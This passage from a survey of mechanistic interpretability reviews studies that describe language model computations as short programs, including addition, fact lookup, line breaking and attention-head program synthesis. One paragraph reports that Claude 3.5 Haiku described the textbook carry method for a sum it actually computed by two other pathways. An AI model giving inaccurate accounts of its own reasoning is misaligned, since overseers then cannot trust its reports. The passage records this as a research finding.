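Researchers can also use RASP to make predictions without proposing an algorithm for a particular model. According to the theory behind C-RASP, the dialect based on counting, a transformer trained on one task should generalise to longer inputs if the task can be solved by a program in an extended version of the dialect that has some access to positions. Experiments suggest that the transformer usually fails to generalise if no such program exists. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked whether these predictions still hold after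 pretraining on large amounts of text.

The tasks were copying and retrieval. In the string a c d c b, a retrieval task might ask for the token after the first c, which is d, or the token after the last c, which is b. A C-RASP program exists for retrieving the token after the first occurrence, but not the token after the last. One also exists for copying strings without repeated tokens, but not for copying strings in general. Direction should make no difference, since every task has a program in both directions or in neither.

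The table summarises two experiments. In one, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did the tasks from examples in the prompt. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on longer ones.

| Task | Program exists | From examples, up to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned, 101 to 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy forwards, no repeats | Yes | Good | Perfect |
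| Copy backwards, no repeats | Yes | Worse than forwards | Perfect |
| Copy forwards, with repeats | No | Almost perfect | Some errors |
| Find the token after the first match | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Find the token after the last match | No | Poor | Some errors |

Before fine-tuning, the theory poorly predicted which tasks the models would find hard. They copied strings with repeats almost perfectly, although no program exists for this task, and did poorly at finding the token after the first match, which a program can do. On every pair of tasks, they also did better on the forward version than on the backward one. In a more practical test, Llama models listed software changes in the given order almost perfectly but made more mistakes in reverse order.

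Veitsman and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy between forward and backward copying to the relative strength of induction heads and "anti-induction" heads, which retrieve the token before an earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the one after it. Training on ordinary text favours induction heads. Ablating induction heads ruined forward copying and barely affected backward copying, while ablating anti-induction heads did the reverse. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads, and the difference in accuracy largely disappeared.

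Fine-tuning did not remove the errors on tasks without a program. These errors also appear in ordinary pretrained models once the text is long enough. When the Llama and Qwen models copied about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-like text, their mistakes almost always began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the passage, which is exactly where the two-line copying program has trouble.

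The theory therefore seems to predict which weaknesses more training can remove, but the evidence comes from fine-tuning a single model, and Veitsman and colleagues counted only training runs that reached zero loss. The evidence also concerns whether a program exists for a task, so it doesn't establish that a model runs that program.

### What the researchers chose beforehand

In all these studies, researchers chose the task and wrote the prompts from templates. Most tests inside models used only inputs that the model handled well. Wu and colleagues kept the two price bounds 2.50 to 7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Prakash and colleagues tested only stories that the model had answered correctly, and Sen Sharma and colleagues did the same with lists. Filtering inputs this way makes the swaps easier to interpret, but it leaves out the mistakes that a faithful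 program would have to reproduce.

Wu and colleagues looked at 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong. The algorithm that checks both bounds still predicted the effect of 71 percent of swaps, so Alpaca may make the same checks even when its answer is wrong. But an algorithm that always solves the task can't predict which prompts Alpaca will get wrong.

The tests also cover only a few variables. Each check in the price task takes up 5 to 10 percent of the residual vector where Wu and colleagues found it. They did not study how Alpaca reads "1.50" and "2.00" as quantities or works out which is larger. The line `above = price >= lower` correctly describes the result of that computation, but the model's weights still perform the computation itself.

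Better search methods may reduce how much researchers have to guess. Arora and colleagues built an automatic pipeline that traces circuits through individual MLP neurons, although they still chose the two tasks themselves. In the first task, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. In the second, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, the pipeline found small groups of neurons for single steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

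It is also unclear how far an algorithm found in one model applies to others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine training runs of each of four small language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. The copying program needs attention heads that attend to the previous token, and these appeared in every run after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. The layers they appeared in varied much more than the timing. If other mechanisms behave the same way, researchers could reuse an algorithm in a new model but would have to locate its variables again.

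## What language models do when they add numbers and recall facts

Researchers who tested how Alpaca checks a price did not explain how the model's weights compare two amounts. Addition lets us study this kind of step more closely because it has a well-known short program, column addition with a carried 1. A model that adds correctly may be running this program, a different one, or something less orderly. Fact recall is harder to explain with a short program because no rule connects one athlete's sport with another's.

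Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of how language models add two numbers at once, without writing out any working.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The model represents any number of up to three digits as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" has four tokens and the answer has one. Interchange interventions on each component pointed to a few attention heads, which copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, and to MLPs in the upper half of the model, which compute the answer from them. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 3,200 in total, are enough for any one operation.

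Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in one of the two numbers or in the result. For example, the number may lie in a certain range, leave a certain remainder when divided by 7, or have a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. For 226 − 68, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158. No single neuron settles the answer, but 158 ends up with the highest total. In rough code:

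```
scores = [0] * 1000
for rule in rules:                     # about 3,200 for addition
    if rule.matches(a, b):
        scores = scores + rule.points  # one number per possible answer
answer = the number with the highest score
```

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the model neither runs a robust algorithm nor memorises the sums. They matched 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one pattern. The matches are approximate, because they required only a 60 percent overlap between the prompts that the pattern covers and those that activate the neuron most. Disabling all the neurons matched to one pattern cut accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. The drop may be only partial because many other heuristics also support the right answer.

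The circuit of the model's own heads and MLPs accounts for 96 percent of its performance, but Nikankin and colleagues did not replace the neurons with their rules, so it is unclear how many sums the rules would get right. Predicting the model's mistakes requires knowing exactly how many points each rule adds, not just the names of the patterns. On average, more rules applied to the prompts that the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together those rules gave the right answer slightly less support.

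### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent a single number. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older open models that Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and in Llama3.1-8B. They found that nine quantities describe much of what these models use about a number a in addition: a itself, and

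cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and the numbers go round that circle once every T steps. The circle for T = 10 is like a clock face with ten hours, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. Combining the circles with a straight line produces a shape called a generalised helix.

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles and dropping any full turns. For 36 + 59:

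| T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | About 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the model's values were exact. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the circle for T = 10, so the circles with smaller T protect against noise. A straight line alone would do badly. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted an almost perfect line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, but adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20 percent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent right.

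To test the helix, the researchers replaced the model's vector for the first number with the vector that the formula predicts. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real vector and 6.1 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of it. A formula fitted to 80 percent of the numbers also worked for the rest, which suggests the model does not represent each number in its own arbitrary way.

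In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. About 1 percent of the neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough to get 80 percent of prompts right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance.

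This is closer to running a program than an ablation is, but it does not show that GPT-J contains a short program. Each neuron's formula has 27 fitted numbers, and the formulas together have about 124,000, while a table of every answer would have only 10,000 entries. The formulas also take a + b as an input, so the researchers supply the sum that the program is meant to compute. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use a trigonometric identity to add the angles, but could not isolate this step. The evidence for the whole account is weaker in Llama3.1-8B, whose MLPs have a different design.

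The account helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gave a wrong number, its answer was 10 too low in 46 percent of cases and 10 too high in 28 percent. The scores of possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. Forgetting to carry a 1 would also make the answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no link between the errors and such sums.

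### One sum through two pathways

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs with 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many are easy to label. They then traced how the features affect one another on a single prompt and tested the result by changing the corresponding signals in the original model.

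For 36 + 59, they found two main pathways:

| Pathway | What it detects in the inputs | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | One number near 36, one near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One number ends in 6, one in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model combines the two to get 95. A simplified program would be:

```
last   = digit_table[a % 10, b % 10]     # 6 and 9 give 5
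rough  = rough_table[near(a), near(b)]   # about 92
answer = the number ending in last that is nearest to rough
```

This program takes the tens digit from the rough total, so unlike the textbook method, it never carries a 1. It gives the right answer as long as the rough total is less than 5 away from the true total. If the error is somewhat larger, the answer is wrong by exactly 10, which is the most common kind of mistake in GPT-J.

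Anthropic's researchers tested the pathways by reversing some of the signals. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column but kept the original rough total. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 9", it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. The program therefore explains the separation between the pathways better than it predicts exact outputs.

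When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the textbook method, including the carried 1. The traced features showed the same two pathways as before, so Claude's English explanation of its steps was wrong.

The model also uses the features that combine a 6 and a 9 when the text contains no written sum, much as several parts of a program can call the same function. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

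The evidence for this account comes from traced examples and interventions, not from measuring how often it matches the model across many sums. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### How far the accounts conflict

The three accounts disagree largely about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in the first account, a wave with a period of 10 in the second, and part of the last-digit pathway in the third. Similarly, the second account's circle for T = 100 and the third account's approximate pathway both give a rough total.

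However, waves with these few periods don't describe Claude's features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and Nikankin and colleagues consider such waves only part of a larger mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence for both heuristics and more structured, digit-by-digit pathways, and concludes that researchers still lack a unified account.

All the accounts can be written as programs, but the programs differ greatly in length:

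| Program | Main contents | Numbers studied |
|---|---|---|
| Column by column | 200 table entries | Works for any |
| Two pathways | 100 entries for last digits and a table of rough totals | 0 to 99 |
| Rotation | A line and four circles | 0 to 99 |
| Bag of heuristics | About 3,200 rules and the points they add | 0 to 300 |

A table of the sums of two numbers from 0 to 300 has 90,601 entries. The bag of heuristics is shorter than the table if each rule adds points in a simple way, such as one point for every answer from 150 to 180. If each rule instead needs a separate number for each of the 1,000 possible answers, the program contains 3.2 million numbers and is much longer than the table.

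The two shorter accounts describe an idealised calculation. Rotation would always give the right sum if the values were exact, but GPT-J gets about one in five sums wrong. To reproduce those mistakes, the program would also have to specify the noise, which could take up most of the program's length.

Accuracy alone would favour column addition, which is the wrong program. Llama3.1-8B answers 98 percent of sums correctly, so column addition would easily pass the 90 percent threshold that Huang and colleagues use. However, none of these studies found a model that carries digits from one column to the next. The result could differ for models that read each digit as a separate token, as Gemma-2-9B does, because they must first combine the digits.

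### Looking up an athlete's sport

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tried to find out how a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The prompts covered 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Early attention heads combine the parts of a name, and five MLP layers then turn the name into a vector. A weighted sum of the vector's entries gives the sport. The team could not explain how these layers, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, perform the lookup, or trace it to particular neurons or even to a single layer.

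One possible reason is that the lookup has no meaningful intermediate steps. In a task with general rules, an intermediate value can represent a property that many examples share and that helps determine the answer. Among athletes, a shared property such as the first name George is little help in predicting the sport, and a property that determines the sport, such as being Michael Jordan, applies to only one person. A useful intermediate value may therefore be an arbitrary assignment of numbers to athletes, such as 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other numbers for everyone else, which is just another lookup table.

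The team also trained small networks to match pairs of whole numbers with arbitrary labels. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the team had all the data.

As a program, the lookup needs only one line and a table, like the earlier example about balloons. With three sports, the table for 1,500 athletes holds at most about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes. So a short program is enough to match the outputs, but there may be no short description of how 50,000 neurons store and read the table. The team decided it was reasonable to treat these layers as a black box and study how later layers use the result, but it also counted the failure as evidence against reverse-engineering everything in a model.

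The argument applies fully only to unrelated facts. English plurals, for example, mostly follow the rule of adding an "s", with exceptions such as "children" that a model has to memorise. A person's name may also give a clue to their sport. In such cases, a program could combine a rule with a shorter table of exceptions.

Facts can also form a chain with a meaningful step in the middle. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas:

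```
state  = state_of["Dallas"]
answer = capital_of[state]
```

When researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This supports the division into a short procedure and a large table, at least for this kind of question. The two-line procedure is incomplete, though, because the model also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. It also doesn't shorten the tables, so the estimate in gigabytes for a whole model still stands.

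### Deciding where to break a line

Source code, old emails and many other texts have lines of limited width. To predict a line break, a model has to work out whether the next word still fits, although its input contains no character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in steps that resemble a short program:

```
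count     = characters since the last line break
width     = length of the earlier lines
remaining = width - count
output    = line break if length(" " + next_word) > remaining else next_word
```

At a width of 40 characters, the fourth line of the Gettysburg Address is "dedicated to the proposition that all", which has 37 characters. The line should end there because only three characters remain and "men" takes four with the space before it.

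The model carries out these steps with geometry:

| Step | How the model carries it out |
|---|---|
| Store the count | As a point on a twisting curve in six dimensions of the residual stream |
| Compare it with the width | Attention heads rotate this curve to line it up with a similar curve for the width |
| Check whether the word fits | Word length and remaining space lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the two outcomes |

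Unlike a straight line, a curve can keep 150 counts far enough apart without very long vectors, and a rotation can match each count with a slightly larger width. A head that performs this rotation attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One such head responds similarly when 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances.

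Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by replacing the count's position on it with the average position for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token should have been a line break.

The program captures which quantities the model computes and how they depend on one another, for every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters. D-RASP could also express the comparison as a `select` with a table of counts against widths. The table's largest entries would lie just to one side of the diagonal, as in the sorting network's matrix. The curves show how the model can store such a table in a few dimensions.

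But the model only estimates the `count` that the program computes exactly. Several heads in the first layer roughly multiply the number of tokens by four, the average number of characters in a token, and then correct for longer or shorter tokens. A classifier trained to read the count from an early layer was typically off by about five characters. Later layers estimate the count more precisely, but the program could still be wrong about the model when the line break depends on a single character, as in the example. The flat boundary in the last step is also imperfect. It ranks a place where a line should break above one where it shouldn't 91 percent of the time.

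The program also doesn't capture an odd weakness in the model. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in lists of code changes, some of the counting heads attend to the symbols `@@`, which can mark a new starting point for the count. They then put `@@` into ordinary prose without changing the line's length. The program predicts no effect, but the symbols diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few with larger effects were mostly related to code. A programmer could add a special case for `@@`, but only after studying the heads on other kinds of text.

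Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into the program's `width` variable, or what it does when `next_word` has several tokens or several likely candidates.

The variables were also difficult to find. The researchers first searched for them directly and made little progress, partly because they were looking for a mixture of the count and the width. They then identified the right quantities using automatically discovered features, but these split the count into ten overlapping ranges, such as "35 to 55 characters". Describing the ranges as one curve made the algorithm much simpler. Gurnee and colleagues call the unnecessary detail a "complexity tax" and have no general method for removing it.

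They also suspect that the mechanism is unusually clear because line breaking is common in training text and the model does it well. If so, line breaking is a favourable case for program-level explanations. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the task with openly available models and finds that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

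## Replacing attention heads with written code

People worked out the programs for addition and line breaking by studying each behaviour at length. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead had a language model write a program for each attention head in four pretrained models. They then ran the models with many of these programs in place of the heads' own attention. This directly tests the claim that a single component is a short program.

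### From attention patterns to Python

For any text, a head's attention weights form a table with one row per token, and each row adds up to one. The program has to produce the same table from the text alone, without seeing any of the model's internal values. Hayes and colleagues found a program for each head in four steps:

1. They ran the model on simple children's stories from a collection called TinyStories and recorded the head's tables.
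2. They kept the largest 2.5 percent of the weights and listed the tokens that these weights connect in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, read the prompt and wrote candidate Python functions. Software ran them and ranked them by how closely their tables matched the real ones.
4. Claude revised the top candidate once, after seeing examples of its best and worst predictions. The researchers kept whichever version did better on stories held back for this purpose.

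The models were GPT-2 small and BERT-base with 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B with 704, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 672. For these 1,664 heads, Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, which cost about $150 in total, or 9 cents per head.

Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *ViewLLM*, a project page from August 2025, give three samples of such programs from an earlier stage of the work. One makes each token attend to the next, which is possible in BERT because it reads text in both directions. Another attends to upcoming punctuation. The third links words that depend on each other grammatically, such as a verb and its object. In simplified form:

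```
for word in parse(sentence):
    for child in word.children:
        attention[word, child] = 1
        attention[child, word] = 1
divide each row by its sum
```

The sample is short because `parse` leaves most of the analysis to a language parser. That parser is itself a trained model, so anyone who wants to know why two words are linked has to look inside another network. The original code also assumes that every word is a single token. If the model's tokenizer splits a word in two, every later link in the sentence is one position too early.

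### The overlap score

To measure how well a finished program fits a head, Hayes and colleagues compare the head's table A with the program's table Â:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where both sums run over all the entries. Identical tables score 1, and tables that never put attention in the same place score 0.

Take a text of two tokens and a program that always attends to the first one:

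| Token | Head's row | Program's row | Sum of minima | Sum of maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The overlap is 1.6/2.4, or 0.67. The program automatically gets the first row right because the first token can attend only to itself. In the only row where attention can vary, the program misses 40 percent of it. A trivial program can therefore score well, so a score means little unless we also know what a trivial program would score on the same head.

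Since every row adds up to one, the score depends only on s, the average share of attention that the program puts in the right place:

overlap = s / (2 − s).

In the example, s is 0.8. The formula makes the score stricter than a plain percentage, since a program must place 88 percent of the attention correctly to score 0.79.

### How well the programs fit and replace heads

For each head, Hayes and colleagues report the score of the best program in the library for that model, including programs that Claude wrote for other heads. In the main text, these scores average 69 percent for GPT-2 small, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for the Llama model. In an appendix, however, they describe the Llama model's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's. This is hard to reconcile with the Llama model having the highest average, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the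 main figures suggest.

All the averages are well above those for random or evenly spread attention. Among individual heads, the best matches reach 99 percent, but a substantial share score below 40 percent. BERT fits worst, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to its processing text in both directions.

The stronger test is to replace the head's table with the program's while the model runs. The researchers did this starting with the highest-scoring heads and measured the effect on perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16 percent. A simple positional pattern did far more damage, raising TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000 percent with only 5 percent of the heads replaced, so the effect depends on which pattern replaces the heads'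 tables.

A 16 percent rise in perplexity adds about 0.15 to the loss. In the earlier invented example of loss and training compute, the same increase would result from cutting compute more than tenfold. The exact factor would differ for these models and this text.

Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics, social situations, and cause and effect. The models largely kept their accuracy with 30 to 40 percent of their heads replaced, although Claude had seen attention patterns only from children's stories. Hayes and colleagues conclude from this that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to that share of heads.

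In every model, programs with higher overlap scores caused smaller rises in perplexity, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9. This may be because high-scoring programs reproduce what the heads do, or because the heads they replace do so little that almost any reasonable replacement is harmless.

### Heads that attend to the first token

In GPT-2 small, many of the best-fitting programs attend mainly to the first token, whatever it is. This token acts as a sink, drawing attention while supplying little information, like the fixed score in the sparse model's bracket circuit. Because softmax forces each row of attention weights to add up to one, a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation with an experiment in which models of up to 1 billion parameters developed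 no sinks when trained with a form of attention whose rows need not add up to one.

Sinks are very common. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 30 percent of its attention on average. By this measure, 77 percent of heads in the largest GPT-2 model and 99 percent in Llama3-8B have one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, the first token received almost 80 percent of all attention on a typical prompt. With s at 0.8, a program that always attends to the first token would score about 0.67 in that model, the same as in the two-token example.

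Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise from GPT-2 small to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model because larger models have more specialised heads, each with a narrower role that is easier to write as code. Stronger sinks may also explain the rise, because they draw more attention to a place that any program can guess. Barbero and colleagues predict from theory that larger models need stronger sinks to stop information from different tokens from blending together over many layers, and they found this pattern among the Llama 3.1 models. But Gu and colleagues found that sinks clearly increased with size in only one of the five model families they compared, so the effect of size on sinks is uncertain.

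A head can attend to the first token nearly all the time and still have another job. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that responds to apostrophes. In code:

```
if previous token is an apostrophe:
    attend to the apostrophe
else:
    attend to the first token
```

The vector that this head copies from the first token is very small, so it changes the residual stream very little. The vector it copies from an apostrophe is the largest in the example. Almost all of the head's effect therefore comes from the rare rows where the condition holds.

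Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the condition holds for two of them. A program that always attends to the first token gets 98 rows right and scores 98/102, or 0.96. It would be among the first programs put into the model in place of a head, even though it leaves out the only thing the head is known to do. Average perplexity might barely change, because apostrophes are rare.

One remedy would be to multiply each weight by the size of the vector it copies before computing the overlap. If that size were 0.1 for the first token and 5 for an apostrophe, the same program would score only 0.49. Hayes and colleagues compute their score from the attention weights alone. They note that many heads in the Llama model attend mainly to the first token and occasionally do something else, and that their broad categories of programs may hide such differences.

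The rule "attend to the first token" can also fail completely. When Gu and colleagues gave models a single token repeated many times, the share of heads with a sink in Llama3-8B fell from 99 percent to zero. Llama has no position vectors to distinguish the repeated tokens, so they all have the same internal values as the first, and the attention spreads over them. In the GPT-2 model, which has position vectors, 62 percent of heads kept their sink. A program that always chooses position 0 therefore matches Llama's heads on ordinary text but misidentifies what they respond to.

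### Whether the code does better than no code

Deleting a head that contributes almost nothing should do as little harm as replacing it with a program. A fair test of the programs would therefore compare replacing heads with deleting them. Comparing the programs with a simple positional pattern isn't enough, because forcing a head to attend to the wrong tokens may do more harm than removing it. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of their high-scoring programs are simple. They also suggest that where a few replacements improved question answering, they may have done so by removing unhelpful heads.

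*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) supports this reading. It found that on average more than 12 percent of heads were inactive in a given context, and that removing them kept accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within about 1 percentage point of the original. The size of a head's output was a better guide to inactivity than its attention to the first token, which on average missed more than 7 percent of the inactive heads. Some heads are therefore inactive even though their attention looks varied, and a program could reproduce their attention patterns without explaining any behaviour.

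Another useful comparison would be with a head's own average attention table, which does not depend on the words. Hayes and colleagues do not report this comparison, but Hassid, Peng and colleagues made it for six older models that process text in both directions, including BERT, in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022). They froze each model, replaced some or all of its attention tables with fixed averages, and trained a small classifier on the model's internal values. Replacing half the tables made little difference, but replacing all of them lowered performance by an average of 8 percent.

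The results for one model, RoBERTa-base, show that the averages still carry some information:

| Attention in the model | Finding names | Film reviews | Judging grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Fixed averages | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| None | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

A program that works better than deleting the head may therefore have captured only the positions the head usually attends to, such as the previous token, and not how it responds to words. Fixed attention hurt grammar judgments most, and Hassid and colleagues found that stronger models lost more performance than weaker ones. But they tested classification, and a model that predicts every next token may depend more on attention that varies with the text.

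### What the programs leave in place

The programs replace a head's attention table but leave W_OV, the matrix that determines what the head copies, unchanged. Two heads with the same program can therefore do different things. For example, if the program attends to the previous token, one head might copy that token's identity, while another copies its part of speech or almost nothing.

The share of the model that becomes code is also small. In GPT-2 small, about 14 million weights, or 11 percent of the total, produce the attention tables. Replacing a quarter of the heads therefore makes about 3 percent of the weights unnecessary. The rest of the model, including all the MLPs, remains neural. Even perfect programs for every head would not explain what the MLPs compute, and MLPs performed most of the computation in the studies of addition and fact recall.

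The programs also skip the steps by which a head arrives at its attention. An induction head depends on an earlier head that stores the previous token at each position. A Python program can instead search the text for an earlier copy of the current token:

```
matches = [j for j in range(1, i + 1) if tokens[j - 1] == tokens[i]]
attend equally to the positions in matches
```

If researchers disabled the earlier head, the real induction head would stop working, but the program would keep running. Hayes and colleagues call their replacements interchange interventions, but the replacements insert the program's output rather than a value from another input. They therefore test only whether the tables match closely enough for the model to use them.

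The best program for a head was usually one Claude had written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. If so, a small library of programs could cover a large model, and in the Llama model a narrow set does recur in nearly every layer. But the finding also means that Claude often failed to find the best available description from a head's own data. The search used only one round of revision and a budget of cents per head, so better searches seem likely to improve the fit, at least for some of the heads that now score below 40 percent.

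### Rules for what a head passes on

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, cover part of what the Python programs omit. The team, which includes the designers of Transformer Programs, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small. The researchers then looked for rules that predict when a feature is active. They describe three kinds:

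| Kind of rule | When the feature is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | One token appeared earlier and another is the current token | "If" … "then" |
| Absence | The same, unless a third token also appeared | "://" … "com", without "twitter" |
| Counting | A token appeared often enough | More active after several uses of "games" |

Friedman and colleagues derive the rules from the model's weights. For each pair of tokens, or of features that stand for tokens, they calculate two scores. The attention score measures how strongly the current token attends to the earlier one, and the value score measures how much the earlier token then contributes to the output feature. When both scores are positive, the pair becomes a skip-gram rule.

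Absence rules arise because tokens compete for attention. For the feature that marks the end of a web address, "com" has an attention score of 0.079 with "://", whose value score is 0.119. The token "twitter" has a higher attention score, 0.097, but a value score of −0.007. It therefore reduces the attention on "://" while adding almost nothing itself, so the feature does not activate at the end of a Twitter address. Someone who labelled the feature from its most active examples would call it "end of a web address" and miss this exception, because none of those examples would include "twitter".

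Friedman and colleagues tested such exceptions by adding the distracting word to the start of texts that normally activate a first-layer feature. The more copies they added, from one to four, the weaker the feature became. Absence rules affect over a quarter of first-layer features according to one statement in the paper, and over a third according to another. These rules become more common in later layers.

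To keep the search manageable, the software considered 10,000 pairs for each feature and ranked them by importance. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Results were worse for later layers, which also needed more rules. The method has no rules for MLPs, so tracing a later head back to tokens means skipping over the MLPs in between.

A hundred rules may be reasonable for one feature, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads with 2,048 features each. At 100 rules per feature, it would need about 29 million rules, slightly more than the number of weights in all its attention layers. The total could be much lower, because some features may be unused and others may need far fewer rules.

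The test was also fairly easy. It covered only whether a feature was active, not how strongly. The positive examples were the texts that activated the feature most, and the negative ones were random texts that didn't activate it. Random texts rarely contain near misses, such as an "If" … "then" sentence that leaves the feature inactive, so a rule that is too broad can still score well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They compared the rules with the features but didn't run the model with the rules substituted in, as Hayes and colleagues did with their programs.

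### Rules from phrases in the training text

An older approach compares a model's predictions with counts from its training text, without looking inside the model. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) uses rules based on up to seven recent tokens. Each token can be kept, dropped or replaced by a wildcard, which gives 378 different rules. After "the tired dog", for instance, one rule finds every place in the training text with "the", any word and then "dog", and predicts the next token from what followed.

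For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The table shows how often the chosen rule and the model had the same most likely next token. The last column is for a fixed procedure that always uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training text.

| Text | Model size | Best of 378 rules | Fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
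| TinyStories | 160 million parameters | 79% | 57% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 billion parameters | 68% | 44% |

The higher figures come from choosing the rule after seeing the model's output, so they do not measure how well a program could predict the model on new text. A program would also need code to select the rule, and that selection may account for much of the model's computation. Nguyen likewise calls the rules descriptions, not explanations. Only the fixed procedure is already a program-level hypothesis, and on Wikipedia it predicts the model incorrectly more than half the time.

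The freedom to choose among 378 rules doesn't account for all of the agreement. Nguyen also measured the distance between the full probability distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. On TinyStories, the chosen rules averaged 0.27 from the model, compared with 0.47 for the fixed procedure. Predictions that stayed the same when Nguyen retrained the model with the data in a different order were usually close to some rule, even for phrases that were rare in the training text. This suggests looking for short descriptions of these stable predictions, since predictions that vary between training runs are partly noise.

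Model size made little difference to how well phrase counts matched the models. On TinyStories, agreement stayed at about 78 percent as models grew from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, although the larger models predicted the text better.

These rules can't cover a name or phrase that first appears in the prompt, which the two-line copying program does handle. They are also short only if the counts are left out. The counts for TinyStories come from a text of 480 million tokens, with a separate table for each phrase length, so the tables may well be larger than the 160-million-parameter model whose predictions they approximate.

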